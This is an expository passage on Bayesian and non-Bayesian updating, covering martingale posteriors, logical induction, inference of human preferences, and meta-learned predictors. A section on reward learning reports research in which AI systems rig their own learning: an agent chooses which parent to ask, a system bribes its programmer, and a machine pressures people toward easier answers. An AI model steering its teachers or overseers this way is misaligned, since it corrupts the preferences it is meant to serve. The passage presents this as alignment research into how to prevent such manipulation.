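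*Martingale posterior distributions* requires the predictions to satisfy a martingale condition. One way to state it comes from 2004 work by Patrizia Berti, Luca Pratelli and Pietro Rigo on conditionally identically distributed sequences, in which every future observation has the same distribution given the data so far. For the coin, the prediction for the next toss is also the prediction for the hundredth toss from now. All exchangeable sequences satisfy this condition, as do some others. The condition ensures that the share of heads settles to a limit in every run, so every run gives a result.

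Meeting the condition doesn't ensure a sensible result, because the fixed-step rule meets it too. If that rule's current prediction is 0.7, 70 per cent of runs end in nothing but heads and the rest in nothing but tails. The size of the later steps controls how spread out the results are. With the original formula and seven heads in ten tosses, doubling every simulated step raises the standard deviation from 0.13 to about 0.25. The designer doesn't have to choose a prior or a learning rate, but does have to choose these steps, which need the same kind of calibration. If the rule isn't exchangeable, the result will also depend on the order of the real data.

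This approach is attractive because a designer can start from whatever predicts well, without finding a prior to match. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* lists recent extensions to quantile regression (which predicts a chosen percentile instead of an average), time series, and mixtures of several populations. The paper applies the approach to data that consist of directions.

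### Learning without observing anything

All of these rules require data, real or simulated, so they don't apply when a system changes its mind by calculating, as with the random-number program. The probability axioms don't help either. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so it also follows from "1 + 1 = 2". Under the probability axioms, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. If φ is true, a perfectly coherent system must therefore be as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before calculating anything.

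The usual Dutch book is too demanding here, because a bookie with a faster computer can always win. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced it with a weaker test. Their system sets prices for mathematical claims, and it passes if no efficient trader can make unlimited money from those prices while risking only a limited amount. The test has five parts:

1. Prices. Each day the system puts a price between $0 and $1 on each of a set of sentences. The price is its probability for that sentence, and a share pays $1 if the sentence is true.
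2. A theorem prover. In the background, a slow process keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might have every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
3. Traders. A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all prices up to that day. Its running time may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
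4. Exploitation. To value a trader's holdings, consider every assignment of true and false that fits what the prover has established so far. The trader exploits the market if these valuations have a lower limit but no upper limit over time.
5. The criterion. A market that no such trader exploits is a logical inductor.

Suppose a system prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share daily. If the prover takes 30 days to reach that sentence, the trader has spent $15 by then, which is the most it could have lost. It then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

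A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the prover establishes "A or B" but can never settle A or B alone. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10. If those prices last, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

### How the market finds its prices

The criterion doesn't include a method for meeting it. Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that meets it with any theorem prover the designer supplies. Its central routine takes a trader's orders for the day and finds prices at which the trader would buy or sell almost nothing.

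In a simplified market with one sentence, suppose that at price p one trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares and another orders 20 × (0.3 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 12 − 30p shares. This total is zero at a price of 0.40, so 0.40 becomes the system's probability for the sentence. When there are many sentences, the orders for one may depend on the prices of others. The routine then relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that suitable prices exist as long as orders change continuously with prices.

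Continuity is essential because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would trade at every price, but one whose orders shrink smoothly as the price nears 50 cents has a price at which it stops trading. Continuity in effect means that traders can read prices only to limited precision.

Two more routines extend this from one trader to all of them. The first gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could take its losses over that budget. The second goes through a list of every efficient trader, adding one each day, and merges their orders into those of a single large trader. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the total stays finite. The algorithm then sets prices so that the merged trader's trade on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars under any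 assignment of true and false, which limits its gain over all days to $1. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the merged trader could too, so none can.

The order of this list is the closest thing the algorithm has to a prior. Moving a trader up the list gives it more influence on the early prices, but the guarantees hold for every order. A designer choosing the list chooses among methods for spotting mistakes, whereas an ordinary prior ranks hypotheses about the world.

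### What the criterion guarantees

The price of every sentence in a logical inductor must eventually converge, because a trader could exploit a price that didn't. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, the trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The trader might end up with one losing share, but that limited loss wouldn't offset unlimited gains. Conditionalization doesn't guarantee convergence when the model is wrong. Such a trader could have profited from every swing of the system that left out the fair coin, and from every swing in the fixed-step system's belief that its coin will end up always landing heads.

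In the limit, the prices also obey the probability axioms. That alone is a weak guarantee, because a program can become certain of every theorem just by waiting for proofs. The more important property is that a logical inductor learns patterns early. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Checking any single input means running the program, and each run takes far longer than the last. A logical inductor still learns to give the claim about input n a probability close to 1 by day n, long before the run finishes. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying those claims cheaply and waiting for the proofs.

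When the truth or falsity of a series of statements looks random to every efficient method, the inductor learns how often the statements are true. If the distant digits of π look random in this way, it gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10 per cent.

Calibration is a related guarantee. Suppose the inductor assigns a probability of about 80 per cent to infinitely many sentences in an efficiently listed sequence, all of which the prover can settle. Then the share of them that are true converges to 80 per cent, if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues show why this condition is needed with an example in which claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every claim in a cluster depends on the same unpredictable digit. A probability of 50 per cent is right for each claim, but if the fourth cluster turns out true, at least 90 per cent of the first 1,111 claims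 are true and the system looks badly calibrated.

They also point out that calibration is easy to fake. A system that is right only 70 per cent of the time when it assigns a probability of 80 per cent can improve its record by assigning 80 per cent to a few things it is sure of. The criterion therefore also limits any bias that an efficient trader could detect in the prices, though this guarantee too is weaker if the share of true sentences never settles.

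If only 70 per cent of an orthodox Bayesian's "80 per cent" claims come true, their update rule has no step to correct this unless their model already covers their own errors. A logical inductor corrects such errors because one of its traders sells those claims at 80 cents. The trader can do this without a hypothesis about why the price is too high.

Conditionalizing a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom produces another logical inductor, whose prover also uses that axiom. A designer can therefore build one system that uses the market to incorporate the results of thought and conditionalization to incorporate new assumptions or data.

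### How far a system should trust its later beliefs

A logical inductor also satisfies a version of the martingale property. The difference between its current price for a sentence and the price it expects to assign later shrinks towards zero. If more computation would predictably raise a price, traders would already have raised it.

However, a system can pass that test and still have no faith in its own reasoning. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe a system that gives φ a probability of 0.5 and is sure it will soon work out the answer, but expects to react by becoming certain of the opposite. Its expected future probability is still 0.5. What it lacks is self-trust, which they express informally as

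P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the system learns that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of φ, it should be at least 95 per cent confident of φ now.

This condition is too strong. Let φ be "tomorrow's probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Given that tomorrow's probability for φ will be above 0.5, φ is false, so a good reasoner should give it a probability of about zero, not 0.5. Logical inductors satisfy a weaker condition, in which today's system has access to tomorrow's probability only to limited precision. That is enough for ordinary sentences, whose truth doesn't depend on tiny differences in tomorrow's probability.

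The market can also price sentences about its own prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents, its price on that day approaches 80 cents as n grows. The price gets so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't tell which side it will fall on. To them, such sentences look about 80 per cent likely to be true, which matches the price.

### What the guarantees cost

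The algorithm is impractical to run because it finds its prices by brute force. It lists candidate sets of prices and checks each against every assignment of true and false to the sentences being traded. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10^40 candidates and about a million assignments to check for each. The required precision also increases every day.

The guarantees also concern behavior in the limit. A logical inductor will eventually learn any pattern that an efficient trader can exploit, but this may take a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on that time as poor, and they call the result theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. A designer could allow traders less computing time, which would make the inductor faster but cause it to miss more patterns. The algorithm also prices whatever its traders trade, rather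 than selecting the questions that someone needs answered.

A practical system can still use parts of the design. For example, a forecaster that records its 80 per cent claims, and assigns a lower probability to the next one when too few come true, does the job of one trader. It gets none of the general guarantees, but it corrects one known fault with almost no extra work.

### Which unforeseen updates to accept

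Radical probabilism has weaker requirements than logical induction and explains less. Foreseeable updates must be rigid, but its other rules apply only to patterns over time, such as a drift that the system could have predicted or a belief that oscillates forever.

Demski adds a rule that links unforeseen updates to conditional probabilities. If a system will learn whether E is true, its current probability of H given E should equal the probability it expects to end up assigning to H if E is true. In the example of the machine with a warning light, a system whose conditional probability of a fault is 0.8 may end at 0.6 after further thought, but it must not have expected to end below 0.8 on average. Demski does not prove this rule and warns that it may need extra conditions.

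An orthodox Bayesian might reply that a system with unforeseen updates is just conditionalizing on evidence that nobody else can see. Demski compares this to living with a perfectly Bayesian roommate, whose beliefs keep shifting for reasons too small and numerous to follow, but not in a predictable direction. He thinks the comparison is useful but incomplete. Hidden evidence would explain the martingale property, but a roommate whose model leaves out the truth might never converge or become calibrated. Requiring a system to do both is therefore a stronger condition than requiring it to conditionalize on hidden evidence.

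Even this higher standard doesn't separate thinking from tampering. Suppose a pill replaces someone's beliefs with a different coherent set. They couldn't have predicted the new beliefs, and the change happens only once, so their beliefs don't swing endlessly. A sensible person would still refuse the pill, though they would accept the conclusions of another hour's thought. Demski's explanation is that a reasoner trusts a particular reasoning process and accepts the next belief because that process produced it.

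A reasoner can trust somebody else's process in the same way. Trusting another reasoner completely about X means adopting their probability for X after learning it. But two reasoners can each satisfy every constraint and still not trust each other at all. So an engineer who replaces one system's probabilities with another's halfway through a run may produce a sequence of beliefs that neither system would have accepted, even if both were reasoning well.

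Demski acknowledged, when asked, that the idea of a trusted process doesn't follow from the axioms of radical probabilism, and called it his view of the sensible way to interpret them. Logical induction does somewhat better, because a logical inductor provably comes to trust its own later prices. These are the prices the algorithm would produce as mathematically defined, which may differ from what the computer stores if a cosmic ray flips a bit. But two logical inductors need not trust each other about sentences that can't be proved or disproved, even when one has run for far longer. And because an inductor treats its theorem prover as a source of truth from the start, the framework doesn't explain how a system could tell that a source had become corrupt.

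A radical probabilist can be relaxed about the prior but has to explain where each update comes from, and Jeffrey's constraints only limit how beliefs may change. Logical induction specifies the updates completely by setting each day's beliefs to the prices at which the traders' orders cancel.

Demski argues that this can't be turned back into Bayesian updating in any useful way. More than one set of prices may balance the orders, and no earlier proposition has likelihoods that would have picked out the set the search finds. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that how their algorithm changes its beliefs is not very transparent, and they leave open whether anyone will find a more principled account of each step. Demski had hoped logical induction would lead to practical tools for reasoning, but reported that he had none to offer.

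A designer who needs a working system will have to get its updates from training or from people. The designer can then use the constraints to check those updates. Researchers have begun to do this by testing whether language models satisfy the martingale property.

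## Specifying updates about human preferences and judgement

People's preferences don't determine the probability of each choice the way a coin's bias determines the probability of heads, because people also make mistakes, follow habits and give in to pressure. A designer who has listed the possible preferences still has to specify the likelihoods. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020) that a prior over human preferences is therefore "of little use" on its own. He thinks that working out how to update it is almost the entire problem.

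### One refusal, read two ways

Suppose a host offers a guest some cake and the guest declines. The system started with a probability of 0.5 that the guest wants cake. What it should conclude depends on what it assumes about the guest:

- A straightforward guest usually acts on what they want. They decline 20 per cent of the time if they want cake and 80 per cent of the time if they don't.
- A bashful guest is embarrassed to accept what they want and too polite to refuse what they don't. They decline 80 per cent of the time if they want cake and 20 per cent of the time if they don't.

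Starting from a probability of 0.5 that the guest wants cake, the refusal lowers it to 0.2 if the guest is straightforward (4:1 evidence against) and raises it to 0.8 if the guest is bashful (4:1 evidence in favour). Both are correct Bayesian updates.

The system could hedge by giving the straightforward reading a probability of 0.9, whether or not the guest wants cake. One refusal then lowers the probability that the guest wants cake to 0.26. If the host keeps offering and the guest declines 80 per cent of the time, the system becomes nearly certain that the guest is either straightforward and doesn't want cake, or bashful and does. These two possibilities predict the same behaviour, so further offers can't distinguish them. The odds between them stay at their initial 9:1, and the probability that the guest wants cake settles at 0.1.

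Armstrong calls the missing assumption a bridging law. In his example, someone who keeps going back to a restaurant for its Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends probably likes the dish. But if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant, their visits are very little evidence that they like it. He concludes that a designer needs a joint prior over what people want and how those wants lead to behaviour.

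That is a prior in the wide sense, which includes the likelihoods, so an orthodox Bayesian can accept the whole argument and keep conditionalizing. But the narrow prior, the distribution over preferences alone, doesn't determine which way a belief should move.

### Why more observation doesn't settle it

A designer might hope to identify bashful guests by watching what they eat when they are alone. This works only if people choose what they want when alone, and that assumption is another bridging law.

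Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of the problem. They model a person as a reward function, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, since a planner can ignore its reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. So even a system that knew exactly what someone would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function. The likelihood of the behaviour under a given reward function is an average over planners, so it is undefined until someone specifies how probable each planner is.

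Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help with inferring a person's goals from their behaviour, although it usually helps with problems of this kind. Some of the simplest accounts of a person's behaviour are useless, such as that they want nothing and just happen to behave this way, that they want to do exactly what they do, or that they want the opposite and always fail to get it. An account that seems reasonable to us, with real goals and specific biases, is more complex than any of these. Reversing both the goals and the planner also adds almost nothing to an account's complexity, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites.

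The result depends on the choice of programming language, because an account's complexity varies with the language used to write it down. Someone could invent a language in which the right account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim the result only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. They propose building in normative assumptions, which observation alone can't establish. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

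### When a system can steer what it learns

A system that acts while it learns may be able to choose which answer it gets. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this can happen. In their setting, a history is a full record of the system's actions and observations, and a learning process assigns a probability to each reward function given the history. A policy is the system's way of choosing actions. They define two conditions:

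- A process is unriggable if the reward function the system expects to end up with, on average, is the same under every policy. Otherwise it is riggable, and the system can steer it.
- A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment fix the probability of each reward function, and the system's actions can only reveal those facts.

In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

P(reward | history) = the sum, over environments, of P(reward | environment) × P(environment | history)

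Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In an unriggable process the expected reward function also has the martingale property, whichever action the system takes next.

The words "whichever action" make this stricter than the usual martingale property. A system that plans to extract a convenient answer already expects that answer, so its beliefs don't drift as it carries out the plan. A tester who only watches how the beliefs change will find nothing wrong, and has to compare what the system would expect to believe under different actions.

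Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks either the mother or the father and adopts the career that parent names. The right career is worth 10 if it is banking but only 1 if it is medicine. Whether the child can steer the process depends on how the parents would answer.

| How the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
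|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the child learns an existing fact by asking either one. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

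The independent case is harder to classify. The child can't push the odds in either direction, but if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world determines it. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards, given a large enough set of environments. The counterpart can look strange, though. In this example, if both parents would say banker, its reward function is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

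A system can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal will be a black win if it plays white and a white win if it plays black. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the program does best by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

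Riggable processes can lead to worse choices. If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point under either career, the child in the last row of the table still asks her and scores 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. But asking her is the worse action by both the banker's and the doctor's standards.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents by trial and error in a small grid containing both parents, some money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step lowered the agent's score by 0.1. In one test, the mother would always say banker and the father would always say doctor. The agent walked to the mother to ask her, then back to the money, scoring 9.5 when it could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. In another test, both parents would have said doctor. The agent avoided asking, so it stayed undecided between the two careers, and took the money. It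 expected 4.9 points by its own calculation but scored −0.1 by the standard for a doctor.

To prevent steering, Armstrong and colleagues define the right reward function as the one the system would have learned under some fixed default policy. In the grid, this policy was to go and ask the mother. An agent trained this way no longer wasted steps or avoided the question, because nothing it did could change what the mother would have said. But they think any learning process that people can modify at run time is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want to prevent steering must settle a great deal in advance instead of correcting the system as it runs. Someone also has to define "asking" and "mother" precisely enough for a machine.

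### A Bayesian with a fixed target

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Armstrong that the problem comes from splitting a system into one part that estimates what people want by a fixed update rule and another that chooses actions that score well by the final estimate. If the second part has information the first lacks, it can manipulate the estimate. Shah's alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a machine pursue the same reward function but only the person knows what it is. The machine maximizes expected reward under its prior over reward functions, so the same beliefs guide both its estimates and its actions. Because the true reward function is fixed, the machine's beliefs about it must satisfy conservation of expected evidence, and the best policy can't include steering them.

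Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) that a fixed reward function can produce the same behaviour. Take a reward function that values cake if a person says "cake" and death if they say "death". Even a machine that is certain of this reward function will press the person to say "death" if death is easier to provide. We can't simply ban reward functions with this structure, because ordinary ones share it. For example, a doctor who may operate only with the patient's consent has a reason to seek that consent.

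Armstrong also objected to the assumption that people know their own reward function. Suppose a machine learns that people usually refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but say they want it once someone has given it to them. If the machine treats both answers as accurate, it needs a reward function that fits both, such as one in which heroin is bad for people who were asked first and good for people who were forced to take it first. Forcing heroin on people can then score well under the estimated reward function, even if the part of the machine that acts hasn't manipulated the part that estimates. Armstrong thinks that being Bayesian makes this worse, since a cruder update rule could ignore anything people say after being forced.

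Shah accepted most of this, and Armstrong added a note saying he had misunderstood Shah. Shah had claimed only that the best policy for such a game won't rig the learning process relative to the game's own prior. If the prior and update rule are bad, the machine will still behave badly, but for other reasons. Proper Bayesian updating on a fixed target therefore prevents this kind of rigging, but the designer must still supply the bridging law.

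A system can also easily look Bayesian in this sense when it isn't. Armstrong's example is a system that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and updates on whatever the programmer says. This looks like a prior with an update rule, but the system can make itself certain of death by bribing the programmer to say "death". A system that conditionalizes on the whole event, including the bribe, stays at 50–50, because a bribed programmer would say "death" whichever was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1:1.

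But this works only if the model includes the effect of bribes. It also needs likelihoods for leading questions, flattery and selective information, and some cases depend on values more than on facts. Armstrong thinks it is fine for a machine to argue someone into trying strawberries, which they may come to love, but not to force heroin on them. Both change what the person wants, and arguing and forcing may be almost equally easy for a sufficiently powerful machine. The bridging law has to include the reason they differ.

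### Using human judgement as the standard

People draw this kind of distinction every day, though they can't write down the rule they follow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed using their judgements directly. In his proposal, called learning the prior, people supply both the prior and the likelihoods, and a machine searches for good hypotheses. Beth Barnes describes a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

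In her example, people want to sort photographs of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds. They have one set of labelled photographs, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and an unlabelled set in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the first set might learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". The proposal goes as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various instructions Z are before seeing the data. One candidate is "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf".
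2. People judge how probable each label is for a given photograph if Z is true.
3. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, and a machine searches for the Z with the highest value of log prior(Z) + the sum of log P(label | photograph, Z).
4. People use the winning Z to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model trained on those labels handles the rest.

The sum in step 3 is the logarithm of Bayes' rule without the rescaling, so the update rule is still conditionalization. Z can also describe a spread of hypotheses instead of just one. People never need to study the whole data set, because each judgement is about either one Z or one photograph. If both instructions fit the labelled photographs equally well, the human prior breaks the tie in favour of the wolf-like dog.

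The prior has less influence when one hypothesis fits the data better than the other. Suppose people find the wolf-like description 1,000 times as plausible as the white-pixel rule, but the rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 and the description gives it only 0.8. After 59 husky photographs, the white-pixel rule scores higher. People's sense of what is plausible protects against a bad hypothesis only until enough data favour it, so the labelled set still needs some huskies on grass.

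In the example of the guest and the cake, step 2 would mean asking people how likely someone who wants cake is to refuse it. The bridging law would come from their answers, so it would include any mistaken ideas they have about guests.

Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, mainly because nobody knows what form Z should take. If Z is text, it may be far too long for anyone to read, and a machine can't search over possible texts as efficiently as it can adjust a network's weights. Some knowledge may not fit into words. A pixel-by-pixel description of huskies for a blind labeller would be enormous, and instructions about how proteins fold might be just as hard to follow.

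Z could instead be a neural network with notes explaining what each part detects. People could then use a "floppy ears" detector without knowing how it works. But a network whose snow detector has the note "husky detector" would fit the labelled photographs just as well, so people would have to notice that the note is wrong. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review, also treats the representation of Z as the central issue, and finds Christiano's idea more valuable as an exercise than as a complete plan for alignment.

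Another objection is that the networks that imitate people have strange priors of their own, so the scheme only moves the problem. The reply is that each network handles only cases drawn from the same source as its training examples, where its prior matters much less. This restriction controls the average error, but a network could still fail in cases too rare to appear in training. The search may also find a Z that only sounds plausible. The method can't exceed human judgement unless people have help using a Z too large for them to read. Barnes hopes that AI assistants could break the task of understanding Z into smaller questions or debate its meaning in front of a human judge.

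### Teachers who send likelihood ratios

Demski suggests letting teachers use virtual evidence to tell a system how to think, including about abstract questions that a system built to predict its observations can't easily represent.

This could help when further observation wouldn't change the system's beliefs. In the cake example, after many refusals, the system had odds of 9:1 for a straightforward guest who doesn't want cake over a bashful one who does, and further offers couldn't change them. If a teacher who knows the guest sends a ratio of 6:1 in favor of "bashful", the odds become 9:6, and the probability that the guest wants cake rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

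In Demski's imagined debate between Jeffrey and an orthodox Bayesian, the Bayesian objects that the system still has a boundary at which it turns incoming signals into evidence, since a camera doesn't send likelihood ratios unless somebody has designed it to. The Bayesian adds that a ratio without an accompanying model gives the system no way to reason about what the signal meant. Demski's Jeffrey concedes that the boundary remains, but replies that a system which learns by thinking can't cleanly separate observations from its other propositions anyway, so a designer may as well let teachers comment on any proposition.

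The boundary also matters because a system that multiplies its odds by whatever ratio a teacher sends can rig its own learning by influencing the teacher. To discount a 6:1 ratio that it talked the teacher into sending, the system needs to know how probable that message was under each hypothesis, given what it had said. But with those likelihoods, it could conditionalize on the message instead of multiplying by the ratio. Virtual evidence is therefore safest when it comes from a teacher the system can't influence, on questions where nobody has a model of the teacher.

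In later work on learning norms from people, Demski assumes that no feedback is perfect and wants systems to be able to reinterpret it. A designer can make this possible by storing each message with the ratio the system gave it and the actions that led to it. If the teacher turns out to exaggerate, the system can then return to its original prior and recompute its beliefs with a smaller ratio.

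## Training a system to update

A teacher who sends likelihood ratios has to judge every piece of evidence as it arrives. A designer can avoid this by training a neural network on thousands of small learning problems like those it will later face. These problems determine how the network should update, even though nobody writes a likelihood for it or tells it how much to change its predictions. In the ideal case, it should update by conditionalization from a prior the designer can identify.

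### The predictor with the lowest loss

Suppose a designer picks a coin at random, tosses it many times, then starts again with another coin. Before each toss, the network takes the results so far as input and outputs a probability for each side. Its log loss on a toss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the side that came up, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

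Let half the coins have a bias of 0.2 and half a bias of 0.8, and take all the training sequences that begin with five heads and five tails, followed by another head. The first ten tosses are equally probable under either bias, and the eleventh is four times as probable under 0.8. Four-fifths of these sequences therefore come from coins with a bias of 0.8, and the share that continue with a head is

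0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A network that answers 0.68 at this point has an average loss of 0.90 bits, the lowest possible. If the coins' biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best answer would be 7/13, or 0.54. The table compares the best predictors for the two sets of coins.

| Tosses so far | Trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 | Trained on uniform biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 |
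| 5 heads, 5 tails | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 heads, 5 tails | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.80 | 0.60 |

After one head, the two predictors give almost the same predictions. Their predictions differ after ten evenly split tosses because the second predictor then puts most of its probability on biases near a half, while the first predictor's prior includes no such coin.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, put this kind of training in a Bayesian framework, and Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, give a short derivation that covers any set of tasks:

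1. The designer draws a task t with probability P(t), and the task produces a sequence x with probability P(x | t). Overall, x appears in training with probability m(x), which is the sum over tasks of P(t) × P(x | t).
2. A predictor q gives the whole sequence a probability q(x), found by multiplying its predictions for each step. Its log loss on the sequence is −log q(x).
3. On average, q loses more than m does by the sum over sequences of m(x) × log(m(x)/q(x)). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q and m are the same. The best predictor is therefore m.
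4. To predict the next step, m averages the tasks' own predictions, weighted by P(t | past). That weight is proportional to P(t) × P(past | t), so m conditionalizes, and its prior is the distribution the designer drew tasks from.

The accuracy arguments for conditionalization have the same structure, but their expected penalty is based on the system's own earlier beliefs. Here it is based on the training data, so the argument applies even to a network that starts with no beliefs. The penalty must still be a suitable one, such as log loss rather than absolute error.

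### Choosing a prior by choosing the tasks

A designer who trains this way sets the prior and the update together, and can't always tell them apart afterwards. A uniform prior updated at half strength, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/2, predicts heads with probability (k + 2)/(n + 4) after k heads in n tosses. A network trained in the ordinary way on coins whose biases cluster around a half, following a Beta(2, 2) distribution, gives exactly the same forecasts. A designer who wants a more cautious forecaster can therefore change the mix of training coins instead of adding an exponent.

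Some update rules cannot be learned from any mix of coins with fixed biases. Such a mix produces exchangeable sequences, so the best predictor ignores the order of the tosses and weights early ones as heavily as recent ones. To train a system that gives old tosses less weight, the designer needs coins whose biases change. Genewein and Delétang's group trained networks on sequences in which the bias could jump to a new value at unmarked points. In one version, a jump came halfway through a sequence with probability 1/2, then halfway through each half with probability 1/2, and so on. An exact Bayesian predictor must average over all the places where jumps might have occurred, which takes a specially designed algorithm, but generating the sequences takes only a few lines of code. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, matched the exact algorithm's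 average performance on 10,000 sequences of 256 tosses.

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced prior-data fitted networks. The designer writes a program that samples whole data sets from a prior, trains a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict missing labels in them, and then gives it a real data set. The main practical attraction of training is that the prior can be anything a program can sample from, even if nobody can calculate its posterior.

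According to Genewein and colleagues (2023), a trained network will behave like the ideal predictor only if some setting of its weights represents that predictor and training finds that setting. They also prove that a network with no memory of past observations can't generally match the ideal predictor, however large the network is, because the weight the predictor gives each task depends on those observations.

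Even when both conditions nearly hold, the loss barely constrains the network's predictions on rare sequences. With biases of 0.2 and 0.8, fewer than one training sequence in 800,000 has exactly 60 heads in its first 100 tosses. After such a start, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.80, but a network that gave 0.60 would have almost the same average loss. So if the network encounters a coin that the designer left out, the theory describes what a Bayesian with the wrong prior would do, and the network may do something else.

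In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed list of regression problems. The best predictor for that training set gives zero prior probability to every problem not on the list. When the list was short, the transformers behaved like that predictor and did badly on new problems. Past a threshold number of problems, they instead behaved as if their prior covered the whole range from which the list had been drawn. A designer therefore can't read a network's prior directly from its list of training tasks, because diverse training can give the network a broader prior, which is usually what the designer wanted.

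### What a prompt can and can't change

After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can update only in context, in response to its input. The prior it starts from is in the weights. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested how far a prompt can move that prior. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on flips of coins whose biases were drawn uniformly, then looked for a short prefix that would prepare each network for different coins.

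The first target was a single coin with a bias of 0.2. Six invented tosses can't quite bring an exact Bayesian to this target. One head and five tails would bring its estimate to 0.25, and the next toss would change it again. The researchers also tried soft prompts, which are strings of numbers tuned for the target and fed into the network in place of tosses. A soft prompt of length six made both kinds of network predict as well as possible.

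The second target was an even mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. No prefix made the predictions optimal, and lengthening the soft prompt to 25 places didn't help. According to the theory, real tosses fail because any run of tosses turns a uniform prior into a posterior with one peak, and this target needs two. Soft prompts fall outside the theory because no evidence could produce those inputs, but they did improve the predictions. Retraining all the weights made the predictions optimal.

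If a trained system has the wrong prior, its designer can sometimes correct it with well-chosen evidence, but only if the old prior could have reached the right one by updating. Otherwise the designer has to change the weights, which also alters how the system handles its original tasks.

Language models add a difficulty because nobody chose their training distribution. In *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022), Xie and colleagues treated a model's training text as a mixture of documents, each generated by some hidden concept. A prompt is then evidence about the concept, and a model that picks up a task from a few examples is narrowing down which kind of document it is in. On this account, a language model's prior is determined by whatever its training text happened to contain. Genewein and colleagues (2025) expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal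 as they improve, but list limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs as reasons they may fall short. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that real language models only partly pass tests of the martingale property and exchangeability.

### How closely trained networks match the exact answer

Researchers can check small networks more strictly on tasks they invented, because they can calculate the right answers. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained agents with exactly Bayesian ones on prediction tasks and on bandits, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The two kinds of agent behaved alike, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal steps.

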